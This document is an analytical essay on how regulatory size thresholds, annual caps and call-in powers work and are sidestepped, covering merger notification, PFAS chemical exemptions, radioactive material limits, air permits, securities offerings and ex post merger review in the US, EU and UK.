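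A newer study, *The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act at Fifty*, compares industries that were more and less exposed to the 2001 change over the following two decades. It links the change to more same-industry deals and more repeat buyers, which fits Wollmann's account, but also to a shift towards larger deals. The effects differed sharply between goods and services.

All studies that sort deals by price have a gap, because many prices are never published. Wollmann, in *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, found no published price for 59.7% of some 123,000 US mergers. Lawyers often warn clients that an announcement can alert the agencies, and after 2001 the number of deals with undisclosed prices grew by nearly 50% relative to those with disclosed prices. Wollmann worked out some of the missing prices from the buyers' accounts. For example, if a company reports $40 million of cash acquisitions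 in a year and made only one, that one cost $40 million. Most of the prices he recovered were between $10 million and $100 million. He estimates that exempt horizontal mergers affected about $658 billion of output between 2001 and 2011, of which $385 billion came from deals with undisclosed prices. A high threshold can therefore leave regulators without the evidence they need to judge whether it is too high.

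### Deals just below the line

Kepler, Naiker and Stewart (2023), in *Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, checked whether deals bunched just below the size threshold, using 19,886 deals from 2001 to early 2020. They found 176 deals in the $2.5 million band just below the threshold, 45% more than the 121 they expected. In the band just above, they found 96 and expected 141.

They calculated the expected number of deals as the average of the two neighbouring bands. The 45% excess just below the line is probably too high, because the depleted band just above it lowers that average. When they instead projected the trend from the bands below, they expected 138 deals and the excess was 28%.

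The jump survives several checks. The real threshold produced a clearer break than any of 100 false thresholds tested within 25% of it. The following year's threshold produced no break. Hotel and property deals, which are always exempt, showed none either, but there were only eight of them near the line. An analysis in Financial Forum reports confirming the bunching.

Round numbers may still explain part of the bunching. Wollmann found 293 deals at exactly $50 million but ten or fewer in each $100,000 band he checked on either side, which is one reason he did not test for a jump. A deal at exactly the threshold is exempt, and the threshold was $50 million in the early years of Kepler and colleagues' sample. Later thresholds were mostly less round, such as $84.4 million. Wollmann also found no bunching in dialysis.

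On balance the bunching looks real, partly because the contracts help explain it. Deals just below the line more often included earnouts, later payments that depend on the target's performance. The buyer's board has to estimate in good faith what an earnout is worth, and a cautious estimate can bring the total under the line. Buyers in these deals were also more likely to keep the target's chief executive or pay for extended insurance for its directors, and these terms may have persuaded sellers to accept a lower price. Kepler and colleagues estimate that a typical adjustment would have been only about $1.5 million in 2001 and $2.7 million in 2019, or 3% of the threshold.

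Their evidence of harm is weaker. Industry profit margins rose by 1.1 percentage points more after horizontal deals just below the line than after those just above it. They also found higher consumer prices after a deal just below the line, but that test compared only three acquisitions, one of which was just below the line.

Bunching also seems to be a small part of the response. Kepler and colleagues' higher estimate is 55 extra deals over 19 years, or about three a year, while Wollmann estimated 324 extra horizontal mergers a year after the threshold rose. The studies use different samples, but Wollmann's annual figure is roughly a hundred times larger. Most of the extra mergers needed no manipulation because they were well below the new threshold, so a regulator that looked only for suspicious prices would miss nearly all of them.

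### Drug projects and technology firms

Cunningham, Ederer and Ma (2020), in *Killer Acquisitions*, studied whether drug companies buy potential rivals to shut down their projects. They followed more than 16,000 drug projects and found that acquired projects that overlapped with the buyer's own products were 23.4% less likely to continue development after the purchase than those that did not. Projects counted as overlapping if they targeted the same type of disease through the same biological mechanism. They estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of acquisitions in the industry, or about 50 a year, are killer acquisitions, made to shut down a potential rival's projects.

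Cunningham and colleagues then compared overlapping deals within 10% of the notification threshold. Companies discontinued 94.6% of projects just below the threshold and launched 1.8%, compared with 83.3% and 9.1% just above it. Launches are so rare in this comparison (1.8% is one in 56) that a few more successful drugs could change the result. Cunningham and colleagues call the evidence that killer acquisitions escape review "suggestive" and do not claim that such deals always make society worse off. In a letter to the agencies, Ederer and Tameez (2022) go further and argue that the pattern shows managers and lawyers knew their deals were anticompetitive, though the numbers don't really show what individuals knew.

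There are other reasons to drop a drug after buying it. *Killing Innovation*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, considers that a problem may affect the whole class of drugs, or that the buyer may be keeping the better of two projects. Cunningham and colleagues tested the second explanation and rejected it.

The FTC ordered Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft to list the acquisitions they had made from 2010 to 2019 without an HSR filing. The FTC's *Non-HSR Reported Acquisitions by Select Technology Platforms, 2010–2019* (2021) counted 819, including 101 "hiring events", in which a company hired at least a quarter of another firm's or team's non-sales staff within a year. Without hiring events, patent purchases and the smallest deals, the total was 616.

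| Value of the deal | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $1 million to $5 million | 145 | 23.5% |
| $5 million to $10 million | 93 | 15.1% |
| $10 million to $25 million | 162 | 26.3% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 84 | 13.6% |
| $50 million to the threshold | 38 | 6.2% |
| Above the threshold | 94 | 15.3% |

These bands are too wide to show bunching, and the FTC did not test for it. The 94 deals above the threshold were not necessarily violations, because the size-of-person test or another exemption may have applied. Counting the target's debts as part of the price would have put three more deals over the threshold, and counting deferred pay for founders and key staff would have put nine more over it. Lowering the threshold to $25 million would have added 122. For these five companies, the level of the threshold mattered more than how the price was calculated. But no dollar threshold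 would have reliably caught the hiring events.

### The case for a high threshold

Most mergers are harmless. From 1994 to 2011 the agencies received 31,464 notifications and took 825 formal enforcement actions, about one for every 38 notifications. Wollmann (2019) acknowledged that the benefits of a higher threshold "could be large", because it would free staff for other cases and reduce the burden on firms.

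Filing burdens small deals more than large ones. Before 2001 every filing cost $45,000, which was 0.3% of a $15 million deal but less than 0.005% of a $1 billion one. The parties also had to pay lawyers and wait up to a month. These burdens are the fixed cost in Bradford's formula, and they are a reason to have some exemption for small deals.

Wider screening could also discourage investment in start-ups. Investors often back a start-up hoping that a larger company will buy it, and they have less reason to invest if a sale is harder. Fayne and Foreman (2020), in *To Catch a Killer*, ask whether more premerger screening for killer acquisitions could itself hurt competition.

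For dialysis, at least, the benefits of wider notification look much greater than the costs. Wollmann estimates that requiring notice of every dialysis merger from 1996 to 2017 would have produced about $2.1 billion of benefits and cost the agencies $10 million. He leaves out the cost to firms, but including it probably wouldn't reverse the result. About 2,000 clinics changed hands in exempt deals, so filing would have had to cost around $1 million per clinic to cancel the gain. The estimate depends on his model of how clinics compete and on the value he places on a year of life. He predicts similar results in many other industries.

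He also suggests a simpler form for small deals, which would give the agencies most of the information they need while putting little burden on the parties. This seems better than exempting those deals completely, since the main problem in his data is that the agencies never hear about these mergers.

Several governments have recently expanded merger notification. Australia's voluntary system became compulsory in 2026. Washington, California and Colorado have introduced state notification rules covering all industries. At the federal level, the FTC under President Biden required companies to supply more information with each filing, but a Texas court struck down the change. The FTC under President Trump appealed and is considering a new rule.

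### What a better number cannot fix

The dollar threshold works poorly for dialysis because price has little to do with local market power. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index described in the previous section makes this easy to see. When two firms with market shares of *a*% and *b*% merge, the index rises by

(*a* + *b*)² − *a*² − *b*² = 2*ab*

If the only two clinics in a town each have half the patients, merging them raises the index by 5,000 points, although the price may be only $4 million. A merger of two national companies that each have 1% of a market raises it by 2 points and may cost billions. A price threshold low enough to catch the clinics would also catch a huge number of harmless deals. Turnover thresholds have a similar problem. Hardly any workable one would have caught the purchase of WhatsApp, though its price was many times Germany's threshold for deal value.

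Choosing the right measure therefore matters more than fine-tuning its level. Market share would be a better guide to harm than price, but the parties would first have to define the market, and they often disagree with the agencies about that definition. A rough measure that firms can calculate themselves may work better, as long as the agencies can still look at deals that fall below it.

A sharp threshold makes it clear to firms whether they must notify a deal, but it also gives firms whose deals are just above it a strong reason to bring the value below it. Ederer and Tameez propose giving firms less discretion over how they calculate a deal's value, and presuming that a merger is anticompetitive if the parties negotiated it to avoid notification. The first change would probably be easier to enforce, because the agencies would not have to prove intent.

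Indexing addresses only the effect of inflation. The original threshold was fixed in dollars, so inflation brought smaller deals into the system until Congress raised it. Since 2005 the threshold has followed gross national product. Kelley Drye's *FTC Revises Hart-Scott-Rodino Thresholds for 2026* (2026) shows that it has risen from $50 million to $133.9 million, an increase of 168%. Consumer prices rose much less over that period, because gross national product also includes real growth. A deal that needed a filing in 2001 can therefore be exempt today at the same real value.

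That may be reasonable if a larger economy makes a merger of a given size less important, but growth in national output does not bring a third dialysis clinic to a town that has two. Indexing also preserves any mistake in the original figure and increases it almost every year. It also gives firms a small opportunity to get below the line by delaying a deal. The 2026 figures apply to deals that close on or after 17 February, according to Foley & Lardner's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Reporting Threshold Increases by $7.5 Million After Latest Yearly Adjustment* (2026), so a $130 million deal above the size line in January could fall below it by closing a few weeks later. Kepler and colleagues checked whether such delays could explain the bunching and found no evidence that they did.

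## Annual caps and the rules against splitting an activity into small pieces

Merger law compares each deal with the threshold separately, so a company can buy any number of small, unrelated rivals without filing. The American rules on chemicals, radioactive materials, air pollution and securities also limit the total, or add related activities together. They differ in what they count, whose activity they count and over what period, and these differences largely determine how easily a firm can get around the rules.

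### New chemicals made in small amounts

Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company must notify the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) at least 90 days before it makes or imports a new chemical, and wait for the agency's decision. A company that plans to make no more than 10,000 kilograms a year can instead apply for a low-volume exemption, which involves a 30-day review. The current eCFR rule, *Chemical substances manufactured in quantities of 10,000 kilograms or less per year*, lets applicants leave out exposure data they do not have, but the EPA generally uses deliberately high estimates instead.

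The EPA assesses the chemical as if the company will make the full 10,000 kilograms. A company can commit to a lower limit and have the chemical assessed at that volume, but it must apply again before exceeding that limit. The agency refuses the exemption if the chemical may cause serious harm to health or significant harm to the environment.

In 1995, the EPA raised the limit from 1,000 to 10,000 kilograms because it had found that very few chemicals made in amounts between the two limits were significantly riskier than those already exempt. The agency conceded that production volume is only an indirect sign of exposure, so it added a second exemption, with no volume limit, for chemicals that barely reach people or the environment. Under that exemption, a chemical's concentration in surface water must generally stay at or below one part per billion. This is closer to Bradford's advice to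 measure what the harm depends on, though the applicant has more to prove.

Until January 2025, a company could start production if EPA did not respond within 30 days. EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024) ended this deemed approval, so applicants now have to wait when a review runs late. At the end of March 2025, 79 low-volume applications were waiting, according to the National Law Review, and a dedicated team finished the risk assessments for all of them within two months. Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) reports that the agency was still taking longer than 30 days in 2026.

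Each manufacturer gets its own 10,000 kilograms, but the EPA also considers the total. When a second company applies to make a chemical that another company already has an exemption for, the agency can approve the application only if the combined volume would not pose an unreasonable risk. If the combined volume is the only obstacle, the EPA gives the first company 21 days to certify that it has started production, or will start within a year of the end of its review period. Otherwise the first company loses its exemption, so it can't block a rival with an allowance it never uses.

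### How the PFAS exemptions accumulated

The check on combined volume covers one chemical at a time, which was a serious weakness for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances (PFAS), a large family of industrial chemicals that break down extremely slowly. EPA's *PFAS Low Volume Exemption Stewardship Program* reports that more than 600 low-volume exemptions were granted for PFAS.

Liskow and Ellis write in *Companies are not withdrawing PFAS exemptions on their own; EPA should*, an article for the Environmental Defense Fund, that companies could make over 10 million pounds (about 4,500 tonnes) of PFAS a year without a full safety review if they used all of these exemptions in full. Actual production is probably well below that, since few companies are likely to make the maximum, but the public has no figures to check. Exemptions from before the 1995 change also keep the old, lower limit of 1,000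 kilograms unless the holder has obtained a new one.

One company can hold many exemptions, and production of one chemical does not count towards the limit for another. Solvay Specialty Polymers USA gave up 18 exemptions on a single day in March 2023. At today's limit of 10 tonnes a year for each chemical, 18 exemptions would let a company make 180 tonnes of related chemicals a year.

An annual cap also works poorly for a chemical that hardly breaks down, because it limits the amount added each year, while the harm depends on how much has built up in water, soil and people. A company that stays within its limit by making 10 tonnes a year will have made 300 tonnes after 30 years.

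In 2016 the EPA asked companies to give up 82 exemptions for one group of PFAS, and they withdrew more than half. A wider voluntary programme begun in 2021 has been less successful. The EPA's page, updated in September 2026, lists 58 withdrawals, less than a tenth of the total, with the latest from March 2024. A withdrawal also doesn't stop anyone from using existing stocks.

The agency can also revoke an exemption, but by 1995, nine years into the scheme, it had not revoked any. About a year into the voluntary programme, Liskow and Ellis wrote that the agency had never revoked an exemption for PFAS. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, petitioned the agency to revoke about 600 of these exemptions. In 2024 the EPA barred new PFAS from the exemption but left the old exemptions in place, as UL, a testing and certification company, points out.

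The EPA reviewed eight more PFAS applications between 2021 and the 2024 rule, and found all eight ineligible because of the risks, because it could not finish the review in 30 days, or both. Eight is a small sample, but it suggests that a fair number of the older exemptions would probably fail a new review. These figures show no sign that companies split their production on purpose. The total grew because the agency examined each application separately and each one was small.

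### Uranium, thorium and small radioactive sources

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) limits both how much uranium and thorium a user may hold at once and how much they may receive in a year. Its general licence, which requires no application, lets businesses, laboratories and government agencies use small amounts. Under the eCFR's *Small quantities of source material*, a user may have no more than 1.5 kilograms in forms that spread easily, such as powder or liquid, at any one time, and may receive no more than 7 kilograms of such material in a calendar year. The overall limits are 7 kilograms at any one time and 70 kilograms a year. If a user processes solid material in a way that changes its form, it counts towards the lower limits.

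The limit on stock restricts how much could escape in one accident, and the yearly limit how much passes through the building. A laboratory that starts the year with 1.5 kilograms of powder could use up and fully replace its stock four times, receiving 6 kilograms, but the yearly limit would prevent a fifth full replacement. An older version of the rule, the NRC's *Small quantities of source material*, allowed 15 pounds (6.8 kilograms) at once and 150 pounds a year, with no separate, smaller limit for powders.

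Uranium can damage the kidneys if people swallow or inhale enough of it, and the NRC wanted to know how people were using these materials and in what quantities. Companies that supply general licensees now need a specific licence, so the agency can get information from a few suppliers instead of looking for every small user.

NRC (2026) proposed simpler rules for companies that distribute other exempt products, such as smoke detectors. These companies would no longer have to file annual reports, according to Morgan Lewis' *Material Changes NRC Proposes Overhaul of Byproduct Materials Regulations* (2026). This may well be reasonable, because each smoke detector contains very little radioactive material, but the agency would find it harder to notice if the total were growing quickly.

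The eCFR's *Exempt quantities* limits the size of each small radioactive source but not how many a person may own. It bans people from combining sources to exceed the limit "for purposes of producing an increased radiation level". Because the ban depends on purpose, it does not cover someone who only accumulates many sources. A school could keep several in a cupboard, but it could not put them together to make a stronger one. Here too, commercial suppliers need a licence.

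Some security rules for stronger sources add together everything in one place. A document from North Carolina's health department, NCDHHS, requires extra controls when small sources in the same location together exceed a set amount. The same sources in two distant buildings would not need those controls. This makes sense if the worry is theft, because a thief could take everything in one storeroom.

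### Changes to polluting plants

Under the Clean Air Act, a large polluting plant needs a federal-standard permit before it makes a change that would significantly increase its emissions. An increase is significant at 40 tons a year for nitrogen oxides or sulphur dioxide, 10 for fine particles and 100 for carbon monoxide. Smaller changes may still need a simpler state permit.

The plant first calculates the increase from the project itself. It has to count other increases and decreases over roughly the past five years only if the project's own increase is significant. A plant could therefore make three changes that each add 30 tons of nitrogen oxides without having to consider the combined 90 tons.

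To prevent this, the EPA treats some separate changes as a single project. In a 1993 decision on a 3M research centre in Maplewood, Minnesota, it listed signs that changes belong together, such as several permit applications within a short time. Its current policy, from 2009, requires a substantial technical or economic relationship between the changes. Timing alone isn't enough, and the agency presumes that changes three or more years apart are separate. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, asked the agency to reconsider. The EPA proposed withdrawing the policy in 2010 but decided in 2018 to keep it.

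The three-year presumption makes the rule more predictable, but companies then know how long to wait. A test based only on how projects are related would be harder to plan around, but it would lead to more arguments, because almost any two changes at one factory are related in some way.

A plant can also avoid being classified as a major source. The law classifies plants by their potential emissions, normally assuming that they run at full capacity all year. Suppose a boiler could emit 150 tons a year and the major-source threshold is 100 tons. Its operator can stay below the threshold by accepting an enforceable limit of 5,800 operating hours a year, which keeps emissions to about 99 tons. Regulators call such a plant a "synthetic minor" source.

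This works only if someone can check the limit. In its 1989 guidance, the EPA therefore preferred limits on things like operating hours and fuel use to a limit on tons of emissions alone, and it rejected limits that apply to a calendar year. The EPA's inspector general reported in 2021 that many of the limits in a sample of these permits, for natural gas sites in Colorado and Oklahoma, did not follow the agency's guidance. Regulators therefore might not have known if the sites had exceeded the threshold, though the finding doesn't prove that they did.

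### Raising money without registration

A company that wants to sell securities in the United States must register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or use an exemption. To register, the company must make detailed disclosures, and it cannot complete sales until the registration takes effect. The SEC's *Exempt Offerings* (2024) lists the main exemptions, and another SEC guide describes the two tiers of Regulation A.

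| Exemption | Limit | Period |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crowdfunding | $5 million | 12 months |
| Rule 504 | $10 million | 12 months |
| Regulation A, Tier 1 | $20 million | 12 months |
| Regulation A, Tier 2 | $75 million | 12 months |
| Rule 506(b) | 35 non-accredited investors, any amount of money | 90 days |

Accredited investors are those who meet certain tests of wealth or professional knowledge. The Rule 504 limit applies to "any 12-month period" (SEC, 2025), so it does not reset on 1 January.

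Each exemption has its own limit, so a company that has raised $5 million by crowdfunding can often raise more under another exemption. The main safeguard is integration, which means treating two offerings as one. The combined offering must then satisfy a single exemption, and it may be too large or have too many investors to do so.

The SEC used to apply a five-factor test to decide whether to treat separate offerings as one, which is called integration (Cleary Gottlieb). The factors included whether the offerings were part of a single plan of financing, involved the same class of security and took place at about the same time. Companies could not always predict the result. In 2020 the SEC adopted a new Rule 152, under which each offering generally stands alone if it meets the conditions of its own exemption (Nixon Peabody, 2020). A company can also be sure of avoiding integration in certain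 situations. The simplest is a gap of more than 30 days between offerings (CertFuel, *General Conditions*, an exam guide).

If the only requirement had been a 30-day gap between offerings, the limit of 35 non-accredited investors would have been almost useless. A company could have held a one-day offering every 31 days, sold to 35 new investors each time, and reached 105 in just over two months. The SEC prevented this by counting non-accredited investors across all Rule 506(b) offerings within 90 days of each other, according to Olshan's *The SEC Rebuilds the Integration Principles Guiding Concurrent Private and Public Offerings*.

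Rule 152 does not protect offerings that technically comply but are part of a "plan or scheme to evade" registration. Carlton Fields' *SEC Deep-Sixes Offering Integration Test* calls this provision enigmatic and says it leaves some uncertainty. Like the merger rule on avoidance, the provision depends on intent, so a company that has written down its plan to split an offering would be unwise to rely on the 30-day gap.

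Caps can also cause the splitting they are meant to control. In October 2026 Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, asked whether the crowdfunding limit protects investors or just makes growing companies raise money several times, with extra legal and accounting costs each time. Gesmer Updegrove's *SEC Commissioner Uyeda Raises Prospect Of $20 Million Crowdfunding Limit* (2026) gives the example of a company that needs $8 million or $10 million. It can't raise the full amount by crowdfunding within twelve months, so it has to wait or find another exemption. The article gives no figures on how often this happens.

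The SEC has proposed a one-time exemption that would let a start-up raise up to $5 million from crypto sales over four years, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Regulation Crypto Assets*. If the same limit applied to each twelve-month period instead, the start-up could raise up to $20 million over four years.

It has also proposed abolishing a cap that depends on a company's size. Listed companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors can use a quick form of registration to sell up to a third of that value in any twelve months. This cap resembles the twelve-month limit on bank deals. The National Law Review's *Proposed Registered Offering Reform* says that abolishing the cap would let smaller companies raise money when the market is favourable, rather than when the limit allows.

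### Calendar years and rolling windows

An annual cap needs a rule for when the year starts. With a calendar-year cap, the total resets to zero on 1 January. A rolling cap counts everything in the twelve months before each new transaction.

Suppose a company may receive 10 tonnes of a hazardous material a year without a licence and wants as much as possible this winter.

| Delivery | Tonnes | Calendar-year total | Total over the past twelve months |
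| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 December 2026 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 20 December 2026 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 January 2027 | 7 | 7 | 17 |
| 15 January 2027 | 3 | 10 | 20 |

The calendar-year cap allows all four deliveries, so the company receives 20 tonnes in 36 days. A rolling cap allows only the two in December. The company then has to wait until about 10 December 2027, when the first 6 tonnes drop out of the count and it can receive up to 6 more. If the cap is *C*, a calendar-year rule allows up to 2*C* in a twelve-month period, and a rolling rule allows up to *C*.

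The two rules allow the same average over many years. The choice between them matters most when harm comes from a lot of activity at once, or when the regulator needs time to react. A rolling cap still lets a company use its whole allowance in one day. To prevent that, a regulator needs a shorter window or a limit on stock.

The uranium rule shows how a limit on stock can help. Its yearly limits apply to calendar years, so a laboratory could in principle receive 7 kilograms of powder in December and another 7 in January. But the laboratory may never have more than 1.5 kilograms at once, so it would have to use up or pass on each batch before the next arrived.

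The chemical exemption uses a third method, in which each exemption has its own twelve-month period. That period starts the day after the EPA's review period ends, according to EPA's *Low Volume Exemption for New Chemical Review under TSCA*. If these periods follow one another, as the wording suggests, a company can still make 10 tonnes just before the anniversary and 10 tonnes just after it. The advantage over a calendar year is that companies' allowances do not all renew on the same day.

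Calendar-year caps are easier to administer because they match annual reports and need only one total. A rolling cap requires the date of every transaction and a new calculation each time. That was a burden with paper records, but it hardly matters for a company that already logs its deliveries, so rolling caps are usually the better choice.

### Companies, sites and the total for everyone

A cap also needs a rule for who shares an allowance. If the cap applies to each legal entity separately, a company can get more allowances by setting up subsidiaries. The crowdfunding rules deal with this by counting sales by companies under common control as if one company had made them. Yearly limits on exports of AI chips need a similar rule.

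Counting by site creates a different gap. A separate chemical rule, J. J. Keller's *Persons who must report*, generally requires companies to report a chemical if they make 25,000 pounds or more of it at any single site in a calendar year. A company that made 20,000 pounds at each of five sites would not have to report any of its 100,000 pounds under that general threshold.

The definition of a site can also be disputed. Air regulators count equipment as one source if it is under common control, belongs to the same type of industry and stands on the same or adjacent land. The EPA once treated a gas-processing plant in Michigan and wells spread over about 43 square miles as a single source because they worked together. A federal appeals court rejected this reasoning in 2012, ruling that "adjacent" refers to physical distance. Counting by site works well for local harm, such as smoke over one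 town, but badly for harm that depends on the company's total.

However well the rules define a company, a per-company cap does not limit the combined total, because it does not limit the number of companies. If *N* companies each have a cap of *C*, together they can reach *N* × *C*. Suppose a river can safely absorb 50 tonnes of a chemical a year and each company may release 10. Six companies could release 60 tonnes without any of them breaking the rules.

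The regulator could reduce every company's allowance to 50/*N*, or about 8.3 tonnes for six companies, but those that had built plants for 10 tonnes would object. It could instead stop granting allowances once the total reached 50 tonnes. This protects the river, but it favours established companies and gives everyone a reason to apply early for an allowance they may not need. The chemical rule's 21-day deadline for unused exemptions would reduce such hoarding. The regulator could also auction the 50 tonnes, though small companies might then be unable to afford any.

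A system-wide cap works only if the regulator knows who is using the exemption, because otherwise nobody would know when the total had reached the cap. Reporting adds paperwork, which exemptions are partly meant to avoid, but a short notice from each user, or regular reports from a few suppliers, would usually be enough.

The limit must also cover everything that adds to the same harm. The EPA had a list of exemption holders and had to consider the combined volume of each PFAS, so it could have refused a second maker of the same chemical on that basis. But a company with a slightly different PFAS received a new allowance of up to 10 tonnes.

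## Powers to call in and undo what was exempt

Thresholds and caps determine which cases are exempt before anyone knows which will do harm. Many regulators therefore keep the power to examine an exempt case, sometimes years later, and to reverse it if necessary. This gives firms less legal certainty, because a deal below the threshold can still be reviewed and undone.

### Suing over a finished merger in the United States

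US merger law never gives final clearance. Under 15 U.S.C. § 18a(i), an agency that takes no action during the waiting period can still sue over the deal later, just as it can over an exempt one. But the agency has to bring and prove an ordinary antitrust case.

The FTC's case against Meta shows how hard it can be to undo a deal. Meta, then called Facebook, bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012, according to MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Antitrust Suit Over Instagram, WhatsApp Acquisitions*, and WhatsApp two years later. The FTC reviewed both deals at the time and let them through. In December 2020 it sued to break up the company, arguing that Meta had a monopoly in "personal social networking" and had preserved it by buying its rivals.

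Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. Sullivan & Cromwell explain in their summary that the FTC had to prove that Meta has a monopoly now, whatever power it had when it made the purchases, which was difficult by the time of the trial. According to the opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025), Americans spend only 17% of their time on Facebook and 7% of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. They mostly watch short videos, which TikTok and YouTube also offer. TikTok reached the United States in 2018, after both purchases, and had more than 170 million American users a month by early 2025.

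Competition arrived without a break-up, as Meta's supporters can fairly say. But the judge did not decide whether the purchases had harmed users in the years before TikTok, and he accepted that it might once have made sense to treat social networking as a separate market. The litigation lasted nearly five years, according to Skadden's *FTC Loses Retroactive Merger Challenge* (2025), and the market kept changing throughout. PYMNTS reported that the FTC moved to appeal in January 2026.

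The court never had to consider how to separate the companies. That would have been another difficult argument, because Facebook has been adding features to Instagram since 2012 and the two apps now look much alike.

### Europe's search for a legal basis

The main dispute in the European Union has been over who may review a small deal. Article 22 of the EU's merger regulation lets national authorities refer a deal to the European Commission even if it falls below the EU's turnover thresholds. The Commission used such a referral to review the purchase of Grail, a developer of cancer tests, by Illumina, a maker of gene-sequencing machines. The deal was below the national thresholds too. The Commission prohibited it in 2022, after Illumina had completed it.

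In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled that the Commission may not encourage or accept such referrals from countries that cannot examine the deal under their own laws (CNA's *Nvidia takes EU antitrust regulators to court*). Illumina had spun off Grail a few months earlier under pressure from both the Commission and the FTC, so the Commission had helped undo a merger it had no authority to review.

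The judgment left one exception for countries without merger control, such as Luxembourg. In July 2025 the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, confirmed that the Commission can still accept referrals from them. The companies have appealed, and Luxembourg plans a merger law that would close this route anyway, according to Weil's *Catch Me If You Can Part II*.

The Commission turned instead to countries whose authorities can call in deals below their own thresholds, as Weil's *Catch Me If You Can* recounts. Iceland, Norway and nine EU countries have such powers, and twelve more EU countries are considering them, according to the European Competition Network's *Joint Statement on the Implementation of Merger Call-in Mechanisms* (2026). The network consists of the Commission and the national competition authorities, so it is not neutral about their powers, but it cites cases where the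 powers mattered, including a merger in online ticket sales that Lithuania blocked in 2021.

Authorities have used these powers sparingly. Lithuania used them five times in two decades (Financier Worldwide, *Merger control and the rise of national call-in powers in the EU*). Geoffrey Gray, a member of Ireland's competition commission, said in June 2026 that nearly all the nine countries except Italy had called in only one merger each (Boyce 2026, *Nvidia defeat would be 'huge headache' for merger call-ins, Irish official says*). But Denmark had called in two on consecutive days in August 2025, including Uber's completed purchase of the company that owns the taxi firm Dantaxi.

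Italy's power led to the most important pending case. In 2024 the Italian authority called in Nvidia's $700 million purchase of Run:ai, an AI start-up with negligible revenue, and referred it to the Commission. The Commission approved the deal without conditions that December, but Nvidia sued over the referral. According to the official notice on EUR-Lex, Nvidia objects to Italy's "loosely defined, ex post, discretionary call-in powers". At the hearing in March 2026, the judges asked why Nvidia had not challenged the call-in before the Italian courts (Boyce (2026), in *Nvidia quizzed by EU judges on why it didn't appeal Italian call-in*).

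No judgment had been reported by early December 2026. Gray expects that if the Commission loses, several national authorities will review the same deal at different times. The Commission already seems cautious. According to Weil's second article, it accepted no other referral based on a call-in power in the 18 months after the Run:ai referral.

Even without call-in powers, national authorities in the EU can examine a completed merger as a possible abuse of a dominant position, including when the deal was below every threshold, under the 2023 Towercast judgment of the EU's highest court. France's authority relied on that judgment in November 2025 to fine Doctolib, an online medical booking company, for buying its main rival in 2018. The fine for the purchase was only €50,000 because the law had been unclear at the time. Doctolib has appealed.

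In October 2026 the same authority went further and applied the rules on anticompetitive agreements, which do not require a dominant buyer. It fined the parties to a 2019 merger between the only two companies treating medical waste on the island of La Réunion (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *FCA Sanctions A Non-reportable Merger*, 2026). One had 80% of the market and the other 20%, so the merger raised the Herfindahl-Hirschman index by 3,200 points to its maximum of 10,000. After seven years the authority could compare the market before and after the merger instead of predicting the effect, but the island's hospitals had spent those years with a single supplier.

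### Foreign acquisitions and national security

The UK's National Security and Investment Act, in force since January 2022, has no size threshold. Buyers must notify the government when acquiring a company active in any of 17 sensitive areas, including AI. The government can also call in acquisitions outside those areas. An acquisition that needed approval and did not get it is legally void (Mondaq's *The National Security And Investment Act 2021*).

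The government can call in a deal up to five years after it closes, according to White & Case's *UK FDI*, but must generally act within six months of learning about the deal. A "final order" can impose conditions, block the deal or unwind it, as the government explains in *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022). The figures below come from Mondaq's *More Screenings, But Fewer Interventions* and cover years starting in April.

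| Year | Notifications reviewed | Notified deals called in | Other deals called in | Deals abandoned after call-in | Final orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2022/23 | 766 | 55 | 10 | 11 | 15 |
| 2023/24 | 847 | 37 | 4 | 10 | 5 |
| 2024/25 | 1,079 | 49 | 7 | 5 | 17 |
| 2025/26 | 1,220 | 54 | 6 | 4 | 9 |

Of the nine final orders in 2025/26, one blocked a deal and eight imposed conditions. Over the four years, about one in eight call-ins concerned a deal that nobody had notified. That share is modest, but the government had to find those deals itself, and the possibility of being found probably persuades other buyers to notify.

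Buyers made 147 voluntary notifications in 2025/26 and asked for retrospective approval of another 42 deals, according to Mondaq's *Insights From The Latest UK National Security And Investment Act Report*. Buyers have a strong reason to come forward, since unapproved deals are void and they may not legally own what they paid for. The article also reports that buyers linked to China accounted for 2% of notifications but 30% of call-ins. The government is evidently choosing cases by who is buying, which a size threshold could not do.

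In the United States, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies, can also examine deals that the parties never reported to it, and the president can order a sale. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a cryptocurrency company with mostly Chinese owners, to sell land it had bought within a mile of an air force base in Wyoming. CFIUS had learned of the purchase from a member of the public.

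An app is harder to sell than land. In August 2020 President Trump ordered ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, to undo its 2017 purchase of the video app Musical.ly. ByteDance had not notified that purchase either, and had already merged Musical.ly into TikTok in 2018. It challenged the order in court and still owned TikTok when Congress passed a separate law in 2024 to force a sale.

### Time limits, safe harbours and other design choices

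A safe harbour is a promise that the regulator will not reopen a case if the firm meets certain conditions. The regimes differ widely in how soon, if ever, they offer one. The table includes a Dutch bill that the lower house passed in September 2026, as described in Mondaq's *Dutch Competition Regulator's Call-in Power Passes "First Phase"*.

| Power | Deals it covers | Time limit | How a firm gains safety |
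| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US merger law | Any merger | None in the notification law | Filing gives no immunity |
| Italian call-in | Deals that may pose concrete risks to competition | Six months after closing | The period ends |
| Dutch bill | Deals where one party has at least €50 million of Dutch turnover | Four weeks, from a start date explained below | It announces or discloses the deal and the period ends |
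| UK security law | Qualifying acquisitions of any size | Five years after closing, for deals outside the mandatory areas | It notifies the deal and gets clearance |

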